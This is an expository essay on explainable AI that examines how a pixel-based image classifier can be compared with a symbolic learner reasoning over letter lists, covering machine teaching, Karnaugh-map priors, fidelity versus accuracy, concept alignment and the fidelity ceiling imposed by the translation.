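# Pixels and symbols when testing whether two learners share a concept

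## What does it mean for two learners to share a concept when one sees pixels and the other sees symbols?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule is hard to determine by inspecting the trained network. Researchers in explainable AI try to give people a usable account of what such systems do. One approach is to show a person a few pictures with the classifier's answers and let the person work out the rule. If the person's rule then predicts the classifier's answers, the two may seem to share a concept.

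It can be hard to tell whether two learners share a concept because they may work from different descriptions of the same picture. The classifier computes on pixel values, while researchers often model the person as reasoning over a short list of symbols, such as which letters occur in the picture. In Håvardstun's master's thesis, *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), for example, a network learns a Boolean relation (a rule built from "and", "or" and "not") from images of letters. A simple symbolic language bridges the gap between the network and the human.

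### One picture, two inputs

Suppose a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel, shows a large A tilted to the left and a small B in the lower right corner. The classifier receives 4,096 numbers, none of which stands for a letter. A symbolic learner with the alphabet A, B, C receives three numbers, (1, 1, 0), meaning that A and B are present and C is absent. Turning the A a few degrees further changes many of the 4,096 numbers but none of the three.

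The pixel grid is the *bitmap*, x, and the vector of zeros and ones is the *letter list*. The *translation map*, φ, is the function that turns each bitmap into its letter list, so here φ(x) = (1, 1, 0). All the bitmaps that share a letter list form a *cell*. Three letters give 2³ = 8 cells, and the cell for (1, 1, 0) holds every picture with an A, a B and no C, at any size, angle or position. A picture with two As and a B is also in that cell, because the list records only whether each letter appears, not how many times.

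The trained classifier is the *target system*, f, which assigns 0 or 1 to each bitmap. The learner's rule over letter lists is a *symbolic hypothesis*, g, for instance "A and B are both present", which assigns 0 or 1 to each letter list. Because f does not accept a letter list such as (1, 1, 0) and g does not accept a pixel grid, the statement "f equals g" is ill-formed. One can instead compare f(x) with the composite g(φ(x)), which translates the picture and then applies the rule. Any claim of a match is therefore a claim about g and φ together. When the two sides disagree on a picture, g may be the wrong rule, or φ may have dropped a detail that f's answer depended on. The translation can also limit how good the match can get, since g(φ(x)) has one value throughout a cell and f may not.

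*Fidelity* is the probability that the learner's hypothesis gives the same answer as the target system, g(φ(x)) = f(x), for a picture x drawn from the set in use. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which an answer agrees with the rule the designer intended. The two can differ when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the designer intended "A and B are both present", and the network gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right. A learner who holds exactly the designer's rule has 100% accuracy and 95% fidelity. A learner who has worked out that the network misses very small Bs, and who predicts all 50 errors, has 100% fidelity and 95% accuracy. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* reports that Zhou in 2004 criticized schemes that score extracted rules on both measures, because no set of rules can score perfectly on both unless the black box is a perfect and unique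 solution to its task.

### Same formula, same answers, same internal state

"The same concept" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Sharing a concept can mean having the same formula. In this sense, "A and B are both present" and "it is not the case that A or B is missing" are different, although no picture could satisfy one but not the other. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2026) treats each such formula as a representation and keeps the word "concept" for the whole class of equivalent formulas. There are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign yes or no to the eight letter lists, but infinitely many formulas that express them. The question of whether two learners have the same formula hardly arises for a neural network, since its weights are not a formula over letters.

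Two learners can share a concept in the sense that they give the same answers on all inputs. This is the usual sense in learning theory. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) defines a concept as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every member of a set of instances. Fidelity measures this kind of agreement, but only on a sample. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which inputs count. A 64 by 64 grid of black and white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible settings, and nearly all of them look like static and contain no letters. A function defined on the grid still gives an answer for every one, so the decision must cover whether disagreement on static counts against a match.

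Sharing a concept can also mean having the same internal state. An *internal concept* is a state inside the target system that carries a concept, such as "A is present", and that the system uses to produce its answers. Matching answers don't show that a system has one. A lookup table with the right entry for every picture would agree perfectly with "A and B are both present" but contain nothing that stood for A. Wrong answers don't show that a system lacks one either, because a network could carry and use a state for A and still fail on pictures where the A is tiny.

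An experiment on drawings shows how hard it is to infer models' internal states from their answers. Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simplified sketches of 20 kinds of object. Each sketch came either as a bitmap or as text listing the coordinates of the pen strokes. For each object, they looked for the fewest straight segments from which the model would still name it reliably. Bitmaps generally needed fewer segments, but the ranking of objects from simple to complex was similar in both formats. They offer two explanations, both consistent with the models' answers. The models may link the two formats tightly in their internal representations, or simplicity may be a property of the objects themselves that shows up in any format.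 This was also an easier case than comparing the tilted A with (1, 1, 0), because stroke coordinates contain enough information to redraw the shape and (1, 1, 0) does not.

### Concept alignment

*Concept alignment* is the degree to which two systems use the same concepts, however each represents them. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that humans and AI systems need it before they can attempt value alignment, which means building AI systems that share human values. We use concepts to discuss values, and two people can use the same word for different concepts. For example, a young child and an adult watch someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a short one. The child has no concept of volume yet and believes that the tall glass holds more. The two will struggle to agree on a fair division, even if they have the same idea of fairness. The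 paper also cites a classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, so a user who told it to watch for wolves would get a system that detected snow.

Rane and colleagues argue for a sense of "same concept" that is close to sameness of internal state. They draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit. The word could refer to the rabbit, to a temporal stage of a rabbit or to an undetached rabbit part, and everything the speaker does is compatible with each of these. Rane and colleagues conclude that competent use of language is not enough and that any judgement of mutual understanding has to be grounded in a shared conceptual structure. They are also wary of inferring concepts from internal measurements, because two systems can have representations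 with similar geometry without using human concepts in a human way. Yet the concrete goal they set for the field is communication with AI that is "functionally equivalent" to communication among humans, and functional equivalence is judged by the answers a system gives. The standard they argue for is thus stricter than the goal they propose to measure, and Quine's argument applies to that goal.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises the claim that values depend on concepts. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers which rewards the person is after. Standard methods assume that the person plans with a correct picture of the surroundings. In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through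 an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she settles for fast food. An observer who overlooks her mistake infers that she likes fast food best.

The test used simulated mazes. A model that inferred only rewards confidently made the observer's mistake. A second model, which inferred both rewards and the walker's simplified picture of the maze, got the preference right, although the walker had reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. When 100 people judged the same routes, their inferences were much closer to the second model's than to the first's.

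The 2023 paper also bounds the gap in performance between an observer who allows for the person's simplified picture of the environment and one who does not. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on future rewards, and let R be the largest reward. The gap is at most γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between how the environment really works and the person's picture of it. The multiplier is 90R at γ = 0.9 and 9,900R at γ = 0.99. A small difference in concepts can therefore do a lot of harm when distant rewards count heavily, though an upper bound doesn't show how much harm it usually does.

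Alice mistakenly lumps locked and unlocked buildings together, much as a letter list lumps together an upright A and a tilted one. But the result is better evidence that values depend on concepts than that concepts must be inferred first, because the model that succeeded inferred both at once. A review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), describes value alignment as iterative and two-way, with people and autonomous agents adapting to each other, which also fits poorly with a strict sequence. The defensible reading of "before" is probably the modest one, that an inference about someone's values can fail if it takes shared concepts for granted.

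### Machine teaching

The letter-image work tries to create a shared concept through examples, so it needs a theory of which examples to choose. *Machine teaching* is the study of choosing the smallest or simplest set of examples from which a given learner will infer a target concept. The teacher knows the target concept and looks for a teaching set, which is a set of labelled examples that rules out every other hypothesis the learner can consider. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with thresholds on a line. If the learner only considers rules of the form "x is at least w", then the two points nearest the threshold, one on each side, are enough, however many points there are.

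Learners also prefer some hypotheses to others before they see any evidence, and a teacher can make use of this. Freitas and colleagues remark that one might teach the concept of a prime number by showing 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, or perhaps just 19 and 23. Whether the shorter set works depends on the learner. The same holds for letters. If the teacher labels a picture with A and B "yes" and pictures with A alone and B alone "no", five of the eight letter lists remain unlabeled, so 2⁵ = 32 of the 256 possible rules fit the evidence. A learner who prefers the shortest formula in "and", "or" and "not" immediately chooses "A and B are both present", but one with other preferences may choose any of the other 31.

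An explainable AI project of the University of Bergen and the Valencian Research Institute for AI, listed among the Research Council of Norway's grants, applies this scheme with the human user as the learner and the black-box system, or a part of it, as the target concept. The teacher is an algorithm that picks pictures and shows them with the network's answers. It can run the network on any number of pictures and still have no compact statement of the network's rule. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) write in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a teacher may have full information about how the target behaves without a succinct representation of it, and may still be able to choose good examples.

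A teacher with the wrong idea of how the learner describes the examples is in a worse position. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a case in which every example has k numerical features, either all positive or all negative, and the target rule is "positive". The learner places a threshold on a single feature, but the teacher does not know which one. If the teacher did know, two examples would be enough, the positive and negative examples closest to zero on that feature. In this construction, that pair is different for every feature. If the teacher leaves out any one of the 2k examples, a learner who uses the corresponding feature can put the threshold in the wrong place. The teacher therefore has to show all of them, which with 100 features means 200 examples instead of two.

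This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and a teacher who can quiz the learner between examples does far better. But the quizzing takes so many questions that they recommend the method for teaching machines rather than people. Human teachers have a related handicap because their teaching is largely tuned to human learners (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014).

### What the person perceives

Each picture in the letter-image setting has three descriptions, though it is easy to count only two. The classifier computes on the bitmap. The teaching algorithm uses the letter list, both to look for a rule and to predict what the person will conclude. The person looks at the picture, and what they perceive matches neither the bitmap nor the letter list.

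Someone looking at the large tilted A and the small B may notice that the A is bigger, that it leans, or that it stands to the left of the B, and can use any of these details in a hypothesis. No formula over letter lists can express the rule "the A is bigger than the B", yet if the network responds to size, that rule may predict its answers better than any such formula. Writing the person's concept as g assumes that the person has ignored all such details. The letters people read can also differ from those in the list, which still has a 1 for B even if the drawing program makes the B so small that people read it as an 8.

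People also bring expectations about the classifier. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, measure fidelity as the match between a person's predictions of an AI system's classifications and its actual ones. They expected people who had seen no explanation to predict the system's correct answers better than its mistakes, which is what would happen if people projected their own reading of a picture onto the system. For the network that gets 950 of 1,000 pictures right, a person who knows the designer's rule but nothing about the network would score 95% on fidelity. Only the 50 pictures that the network gets wrong can distinguish that person from someone who has learned how the network behaves.

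## How did the mismatch arise in the letter-image experiments?

A program that explains a classifier by examples can choose good pictures only if it predicts what a person will conclude from them. The researchers therefore needed a model of the person that a computer could run. The mismatch arose because the model they chose works on letters rather than pixels.

The *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* project develops mathematical measures of how simple an example is, which are meant to agree with what human learners find simple. Håvardstun's thesis, also called *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI*, is a proof of concept for the basic system in the project's proposal. Any such system has to measure how complex people find the task and mimic their reasoning about it, and the thesis addresses both problems.

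The University of Bergen's project page lists a workshop paper from the same year, *On the trade-off between fidelity and teaching complexity*, by Håvardstun and four colleagues. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023) give an answer to both problems in the full paper, *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features*, which followed at a machine learning conference. They measure a picture's complexity by the number of letters in it and model the person as someone who simplifies Boolean functions with a Karnaugh map, a diagram from circuit design.

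The person in these experiments gets no written rule and forms an explanation in their own internal language. The paper counts this as an advantage of explaining by example, but it also means an experimenter can't read the person's rule directly. The experimenter has to ask for it or infer it from the person's answers to new pictures.

### The pictures and the network

The letters in the pictures vary in size and angle, and a convolutional neural network learns the Boolean function. This network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the bitmap. The first filters respond to local patterns such as edges, later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces the answer. Running each filter over the whole picture helps somewhat when a letter has moved, but much less when it has turned or shrunk, so the network has to learn from its training pictures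 that rotation and size don't change the answer.

At this stage, the labels are already based on the list of letters in each picture rather than on its bitmap. A Boolean function of letters gives the same label to every picture containing the same letters, so a huge upright A and a tiny A lying on its side count as the same case. Training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces most of these labels, but the trained network may still miss the tiny A, or get its answers without detecting letters at all.

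Varying the letters makes some wrong rules less successful. If the alphabet had only A and B, always at the same size, a network could answer "are both present?" by measuring the total ink, since two letters use more than one. When sizes vary, a large A can use more ink than a small A and a small B together, so the ink rule sometimes fails. It may still work on many pictures, and a network could combine it with other clues.

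### A learner with a Karnaugh map

A learner's *prior* is its ranking of hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Ferri (2021), in the talk *Comparing Learning Systems with Machine Teaching*, gave two examples of patterns that people complete easily. "Twinkle twinkle little" continues with "star", but only for someone who knows the song. "On off on off on" continues with "off", which the sequence itself suggests. Ferri argued that people and machines cannot interact reliably unless they properly understand each other's priors.

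Håvardstun and colleagues assume that the human learner has a strong prior based on Karnaugh maps. Maurice Karnaugh published the method in 1953 to simplify the logic of electrical circuits. The map is a truth table arranged so that neighbouring squares differ in exactly one input. With two letters it has four squares, and the function "at least one of A and B is present" looks like this:

| | B absent | B present |
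|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 0 | 1 |
| **A present** | 1 | 1 |

Reading off the three 1s one at a time gives the rule "B without A, or A without B, or A with B", which mentions letters six times. Grouping neighbouring 1s on the map gives a shorter rule. The bottom row is all 1s, so B makes no difference when A is present, and the row reduces to "A". The right-hand column reduces to "B" in the same way. These two groups cover every 1, so the rule becomes "A or B", which mentions letters twice.

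Changing the bottom right square to 0 gives "exactly one of A and B is present". The two remaining 1s touch only at a corner, so they do not form a group, and the shortest rule of this form is "A without B, or B without A", with four mentions. A learner who prefers short rules will therefore favour "at least one" over "exactly one" when the evidence fits both.

Three letters need eight squares, in two rows of four. If the columns are ordered "neither B nor C", "C only", "both", "B only", neighbours still differ in one letter, and the last column counts as a neighbour of the first. A group of two squares can be described with one fewer letter, and a group of four with two fewer.

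The choice of prior has some basis in research. The paper cites Jacob Feldman's 2000 research on Boolean complexity in human concept learning, which found that people have more trouble learning a concept when its shortest formula is longer. That is evidence about how hard people find different concepts, but it doesn't show that they group squares or that they describe a picture only by its letters.

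Each square of the Karnaugh map stands for a whole cell of bitmaps, and this substitution matters more here than it did in the labels. In the letter-image experiments, the network receives a drawing, the simulated learner receives a square, and the translation map φ links the two. *KarNet* (2019), a system for simplifying Boolean functions, also uses a convolutional network and a Karnaugh map, but its network takes the map itself as the input image, so the image contains the squares needed for the simplification.

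### Predicting what the learner will conclude

A learner who has seen only a few pictures has an incomplete map. To illustrate how a teacher could use the prior, suppose that a simplified learner fills the gaps in whichever way allows the shortest rule, and that the target is "A and B are both present".

The teacher starts with a blank picture, labelled "no", and a picture of A and B, labelled "yes". Four rules fit: "A", "B", "A or B" and "A and B". The correct rule is "A and B", but the learner settles on "A" or "B" because they are the shortest. The teacher adds A alone, labelled "no", which leaves "B" and "A and B", and the learner picks "B". The teacher then adds B alone, also labelled "no", which leaves only "A and B", and the learner picks it.

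This learner doesn't need the blank picture. Without it, the only other rule that fits is "both or neither", which the prior excludes because it is longer than "A and B". A learner with no preference among the 16 possible rules would need all four pictures. If pictures are drawn at random and all four letter lists are equally common, it takes a little over seven on average (4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1) to collect the three this learner needs.

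After the first two pictures in the example, many people would probably guess "A and B" because the only "yes" picture contained both letters, but the simulated learner guesses a single letter. A teacher who relied on the simulation to predict people's guesses would keep adding pictures for a person who already had the answer. For other targets, the same difference could make the teacher stop too soon.

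### Simple examples against high fidelity

Many methods for explaining a black box produce a rule. A short rule is easy to understand but misses some of the system's behaviour, while a longer one captures more but is harder to follow. Håvardstun and colleagues instead consider the complexity of the examples, and their procedure optimises it together with how faithfully the person captures the system's behaviour.

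Part of the group had already worked on measuring the size of examples as well as counting them, in a 2019 paper on "teaching size" that the University of Bergen page also lists. By count alone, a set of one crowded picture is smaller than a set of two nearly empty ones. If size is instead the number of letters present, a blank picture has size 0, a picture of A has size 1, and a picture of A, B and C has size 3.

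A three-letter case illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that a network answers "yes" whenever A is present, except when B and C are there too, that all eight letter lists are equally common, and that the network gives the same answer for all pictures with the same letter list. The teacher could show the simplified learner two pictures containing one letter in total, a blank labelled "no" and A alone labelled "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "A", which agrees with the network on seven of the eight letter lists, a fidelity of 87.5%.

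To reach 100%, the teacher has to get the learner to the rule "A without B, or A without C". That takes five pictures. A with B and A with C are labelled "yes", while B alone, C alone and all three letters together are labelled "no". If any one of these pictures is missing, the rest also fit another rule that is at least as short as the right one. The five pictures contain nine letters, so the last 12.5 percentage points require eight more letters and three more pictures. Whether the gain is worth the additions depends on the pictures in use. If A, B and C occurred together in only 1% of them, the rule "A" would already have a fidelity of 99%.

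Counting letters also substitutes the letter list for the bitmap. A small, tilted A counts the same as a large upright one, though a person may need longer to recognise the tilted one. The measure also doesn't account for how hard it is to notice a missing letter. A learner who sees A alone labelled "no" has to realise that the absence of B is informative.

Two bitmaps from the same cell have the same cost and the same predicted effect on the simulated learner, so a program that compared only these two quantities could not distinguish them. But the network may answer them differently. For the two-letter target with four equally common letter lists, suppose the network answers "no" whenever A or B is missing, and "yes" on 95% of the pictures with both, because it misses the smallest Bs. The rule "A and B" then has a fidelity of 98.75%. If the teacher happens to pick one of the pictures with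 a B that the network misses, all three teaching pictures have the answer "no". The simulated learner then infers that the answer is always "no", and its fidelity drops to 76.25%.

Showing this learner two pictures of A and B, one labeled 0 and the other 1, would not help. It would have to put both labels in the same square, and no rule over letter lists fits both. A person looking at the same pictures might notice that one B is much smaller.

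The formal theory of machine teaching rules out this situation by assumption. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2024) describes a model in which the target belongs to a known class of concepts and the learner can reconstruct it from the teacher's examples. The paper cites the letter-image work as an application of the theory to explainable AI. But a trained network that gives different answers within a cell is not a Boolean function of the letters. It therefore lies outside the simulated learner's class, and no set of examples can enable that learner to reconstruct it exactly. Applications to real networks must therefore accept a degree of fidelity instead of the exact reconstruction that the theory requires.

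### What people learned from the examples

Håvardstun and colleagues tested in several studies whether the examples their framework generates can teach people these Boolean functions. People identified the functions more successfully from these examples than from randomly sampled ones. This is evidence that the simulated learner is good enough to be useful, since a model unrelated to human reasoning would be a poor guide to which pictures people need.

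The advantage over random sampling is weaker evidence for the Karnaugh map in particular. The framework selects for examples that are informative and low in complexity, and random sampling selects for neither, so some of the advantage could come from less crowded pictures. Comparing against random pictures with the same number of letters would separate the two effects, as would comparing against pictures chosen for a learner with a different preference for short rules.

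The studies concern Boolean functions of the letters, so the letter list determines the correct answer. This measure of success is closer to accuracy than to fidelity, because predicting the network's mistakes doesn't count as success.

The studies also explored the effect of telling people which features are essential. This could matter because each extra feature a learner considers greatly increases the number of possible rules. Someone who attends only to A and B has four possible descriptions of a picture and 16 possible rules. If they also consider whether any letter leans and whether any letter is large, they have up to 16 descriptions and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. In the three-picture lesson for "A and B", suppose that the only picture with a leaning letter is the one labelled "yes". "Some letter leans" then fits all the evidence and is shorter than "A and B", so a preference for simple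 rules, which helped the teacher before, now leads the learner to the wrong answer. A program that chose the lesson by letter list alone could not have taken this into account, because the lists are the same whether or not the letters lean.

Telling people that only the letters matter removes such rules from consideration. In effect, it asks them to apply φ themselves, which makes the simulated learner a better model of them. It doesn't change the network. The features are essential to the function the network was supposed to learn, but if the trained network also responds to size, the instruction steers people away from the detail they need to predict its mistakes.

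The paper reports t-tests on every pair of three groups, labelled I, II and III. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference between group means at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The p-values were 0.0297 for groups I and II, 0.0013 for groups I and III, and 0.0747 for groups II and III. At the usual threshold of 0.05, group I differs significantly from each of the others, but the difference between II and III is not significant.

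However, running three tests raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, a common and conservative remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0167 here. Only the difference between groups I and III is significant at that threshold. The result for I and II is suggestive, and the p-value of 0.0747 for II and III is not evidence that those groups were the same. These p-values do not measure how large the differences were.

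### What "aligned" means in this work

Håvardstun and colleagues call their system aligned when the simulated learner, L_M, has a prior similar to that of the human learner, L_H. The idea is older than the letter-image paper, since the University of Bergen page includes a 2021 chapter by Hernández-Orallo and Ferri on aligning priors between machines and humans.

The definition suits the purpose because the teacher tests examples on L_M to choose examples for L_H, and the results carry over only if the two learners generalise in similar ways. Teaching suffers when they don't. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), in which a neural network taught Boolean concepts to people, attributes part of the participants' difficulty to their prior, which differed from the simulated student's and gave too much weight to colour.

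Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree and is hard to establish from a single lesson. Two learners can have quite different priors and still agree after three well-chosen pictures, because good teaching examples rule out most hypotheses. Their answers after one or two pictures, when many hypotheses are still possible, reveal more about which ones each learner prefers.

Other researchers use the word differently. *Representational Alignment* (2024) examines whether an expert teacher whose internal representations differ from the student's is better than a less expert teacher whose representations are closer. This usage concerns how teacher and student represent the material, whereas the letter-image definition concerns which hypotheses two learners favour. Concept alignment between a person and the classifier they are trying to understand is different from both.

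The letter-image definition does not include the classifier, f. If the simulated learner and a person have identical priors and both conclude "A and B" from the same three pictures, the system is perfectly aligned in the paper's sense, whether the network detects the two letters or responds to a mixture of ink and edges. If an engineer replaced the network with another that gave the same answers on those three pictures, both learners would still say "A and B", even if the new network's answers differed from theirs on most other pictures.

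## How much does a letter list lose, and how far does that limit a match?

Variation in the network's answers among pictures with the same letters limits how closely any rule over letter lists can match the network. A researcher can measure this variation by running the network on many pictures, without knowing how it works inside.

### When a rule can match exactly

Some rule g reproduces the network f on every picture if and only if, within each cell, f gives every picture the same answer. If f does this, g can assign each cell's answer to that cell's letter list, so g(φ(x)) = f(x) for every picture x. Conversely, if some g matches f everywhere, then any two pictures x and x′ in the same cell have the same letter list, so f(x) = g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) = f(x′).

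So if the network gives different answers to two pictures from the same cell, no formula can match it exactly, however long the formula is. Confirming an exact match is much harder, because the researcher would have to check every picture or prove something about the network that covers them all.

Losing a detail limits the match only if f responds to that detail. A black and white bitmap of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 bits to store, while a letter list for A and B takes two. If a network answers "yes" exactly when both letters are present, at any size, angle and position, the list discards nearly all of the picture and still allows an exact match. But if a network answers "yes" exactly when the top left pixel is dark, a translation that drops only that pixel loses a single bit and leaves two pictures in each cell, one answered "yes" and the other "no". If the two are equally common, any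 rule based on the translation will be right half the time.

The network reduces each picture to one yes or no, which compresses it even more than a letter list does, so compression alone is not an objection to the list.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) expresses the same idea in statistical terms. It calls concepts "sufficient" when their scores are sufficient statistics for the model's output, which means that once the scores are known, the rest of the picture gives no more information about the output. For a network that always gives the same answer to the same picture, this is the exact-match condition, except that it need not hold for pictures that never occur.

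For surrogate explainers, which fit a simple model to a black box's answers around one input, *bLIMEy* (2019) requires a one-to-one correspondence between the original data and the simplified description, to keep unnecessary randomness out of the explanations. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) likewise warns that explanations are less faithful without this correspondence. A letter list falls far short of this requirement, because each list stands for an enormous number of pictures.

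However, a translation must be one-to-one only if a researcher wants an exact match with every possible classifier. If two pictures share a description, some possible classifier gives them different answers. An exact match with one particular classifier is still possible if that classifier gives the same answer to all pictures that share a description.

### The fidelity ceiling

When the network f gives different answers to pictures in the same cell, every rule disagrees with f on some of them. Let p(z) be the share of pictures in cell z to which f answers "yes". A rule agrees with f on a share p(z) of these pictures if it assigns "yes" to the cell, and on 1 − p(z) if it assigns "no". The best rule assigns f's more frequent answer and agrees with f on a share max(p(z), 1 − p(z)).

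A choice in one cell doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the best rule takes the majority answer in every cell. Its fidelity is the *fidelity ceiling*. If P(z) is the share of all pictures that fall in cell z, then

ceiling = Σ P(z) · max(p(z), 1 − p(z)), summed over all cells.

Take a network that an engineer has trained on "A and B", with a two-letter alphabet and four equally common cells.

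| Letters present | Share of "yes" answers, p(z) | Best answer for the cell | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | no | 1.00 |
| B only | 0.02 | no | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.10 | no | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 |

The last column averages 0.945. The rule "A and B" gives exactly the four best answers, so it reaches the ceiling, and each of the other 15 rules over the two letters does worse.

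The ceiling shows how much of a disagreement comes from the translation and how much from the choice of rule. A learner who believes the rule is simply "A" agrees with the network on 74.5% of the pictures. Of the 25.5 percentage points of disagreement, 5.5 come from the translation and 20 from the choice of rule. Better examples could recover the 20 points, but a learner who receives only letter lists can't recover the 5.5 from any examples.

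*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduces the same quantity in a more general setting. Its completeness score depends on how well the best possible function of a set of concepts recovers a model's predictions. The paper's experiments look for that function by training a small neural network with 500 hidden units. For letter lists with a short alphabet, counting the network's answers in each cell gives the best function without any training.

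Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, prove a formula of this kind for a single concept that is either present or absent. They code the model's answers as +1 and −1. The best achievable recovery is then one half plus half the absolute value of the mean answer, averaged over the cases "present" and "absent". In a cell where the share of "yes" answers is p, the mean answer is 2p − 1. One half plus half its absolute value equals max(p, 1 − p), so the formula gives the same ceiling.

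In the example, knowing only whether A is present, or only whether B is, does not raise the best achievable fidelity. The network answers "yes" to exactly half of the pictures with an A and to 1% of those without one, so the formula gives a learner who knows only whether A is present a ceiling of (0.50 + 0.99)/2 = 0.745. For B, the ceiling is (0.54 + 0.95)/2, which is also 0.745. A learner who ignored the picture and always said "no" would score the same. Knowing about both letters raises the ceiling by 20 points.

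Testing letters individually can badly understate what the whole list provides. The completeness paper motivates its score with an exclusive-or example, where this effect is as large as possible. If a network answered "yes" when exactly one of A and B was present and "no" otherwise, a learner given only one of the letters would have 50% accuracy, while a learner given both could reach 100%.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the lowest error that any function of the concepts can reach, for any numerical output. The error is measured as root mean squared error, so the best function of a letter list reports the probability p(z), for example "yes with probability 0.9" when both letters are present. In the example, its error is 0.223, compared with 0.235 for the rule "A and B". Reporting a probability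 instead of a definite yes or no therefore helps only slightly here, and the remaining error comes from the translation.

Their concepts come from the network's internal layers rather than from a list of letters in the picture, but the same reasoning about the lowest reachable error applies. They also point out that the error of any particular function is an upper bound on the lowest one. The fidelity of any rule a researcher has tested is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling. If "A and B" scores 0.945, the ceiling is at least 0.945, even if the researcher hasn't measured p(z) for any cell.

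A low ceiling shows a limit of the language of letters as a whole. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as simpler models that answer chosen questions about a system, and suggests treating some interpretability debates as questions about the "residual risk" of a whole class of explanations. For the example network, the class of all rules over A and B has a residual risk of 5.5%. To do better, a researcher has to give the learner something else to reason with, such as the sizes of the letters.

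### The loss in bits

The ceiling depends only on the best guess in each cell, so it can miss changes in how certain that guess is. *Conditional entropy* takes this into account. It measures how much uncertainty about the network's answer remains once someone knows the letter list. For a single cell, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the network always gives the same answer and 1 when it gives each answer half the time. The conditional entropy H(f | letter list) is the average of h(p(z)) over the cells, weighted by how common they are.

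In the example, the four cells have uncertainties of 0, 0.14, 0.47 and 0.47 bits, which average about 0.27. Someone without the letters knows only that the network outputs "yes" for 25.5% of pictures, which leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty. The letter list therefore removes 0.55 bits and leaves about a third of the uncertainty.

The whole 0.27 bits of uncertainty is due to the translation because the network f is deterministic. A person with the full bitmap and enough computing power could work out the network's answer exactly, so any uncertainty that remains with the letter list comes from details that φ discarded. If a classifier instead flipped its answer at random 5% of the time, 0.29 bits of uncertainty would remain even with the full bitmap, and a researcher would have to subtract them before attributing the rest to the translation.

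A small conditional entropy guarantees a high ceiling. The curve h(p) lies on or above the straight lines joining its value of 0 at each end to its value of 1 in the middle, so h(p) is at least twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. The gap between the ceiling and 100% is therefore at most half the conditional entropy. In the example, this bound is 13.5 percentage points, and the actual gap is 5.5.

The two measures can still give different impressions. Knowing whether A is present leaves the best achievable fidelity at 0.745 but removes 0.28 of the 0.82 bits of uncertainty, because the absence of an A raises the probability of a "no" from 74.5% to 99%. The learner's guess stays the same, but they now know when to rely on it. This helps someone who has to decide which of the network's answers to check, a benefit that fidelity doesn't measure.

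Entropy also lets us weigh how much information a summary contains against how useful that information is. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) describes the information bottleneck as a method that looks for a summary Z of an input X that helps to predict a quantity Y. It maximises I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z), where I(Y; Z) is the number of bits about Y that the summary retains, I(X; Z) is the number of bits about the input that it contains, and β sets how heavily the bits about the input count against the summary.

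In the example, the letter list contains 2 bits about the picture, because the four possible lists are equally common, and 0.55 bits about the network's answer. A shorter summary that recorded only whether both letters were present would contain 0.81 bits about the picture and 0.52 about the answer, and its ceiling would also be 0.945. Most of the information in the letter list is therefore useless for predicting this network's answer, and the list also leaves out details that the network uses.

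Sanneman and colleagues also tested whether these quantities relate to people's mental workload and understanding. Participants learned about reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an automated agent might reach, from summaries that grouped features together. The agent either navigated a grid or collected coloured samples. In both settings, summaries with more bits about the input were associated with higher mental workload, and larger errors in the rewards predicted from a summary were associated with a poorer grasp of which features mattered. A measure of understanding based on the agent's behaviour was related to those errors only in the grid setting. The results give some reason to think that information lost in a summary affects what people understand, though none of the participants was studying an image classifier.

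### Fidelity against accuracy

"A and B" is 100% accurate because it is the designer's own rule. Its fidelity of 94.5% must also be the network's accuracy, since both figures are the share of pictures on which the network agrees with "A and B".

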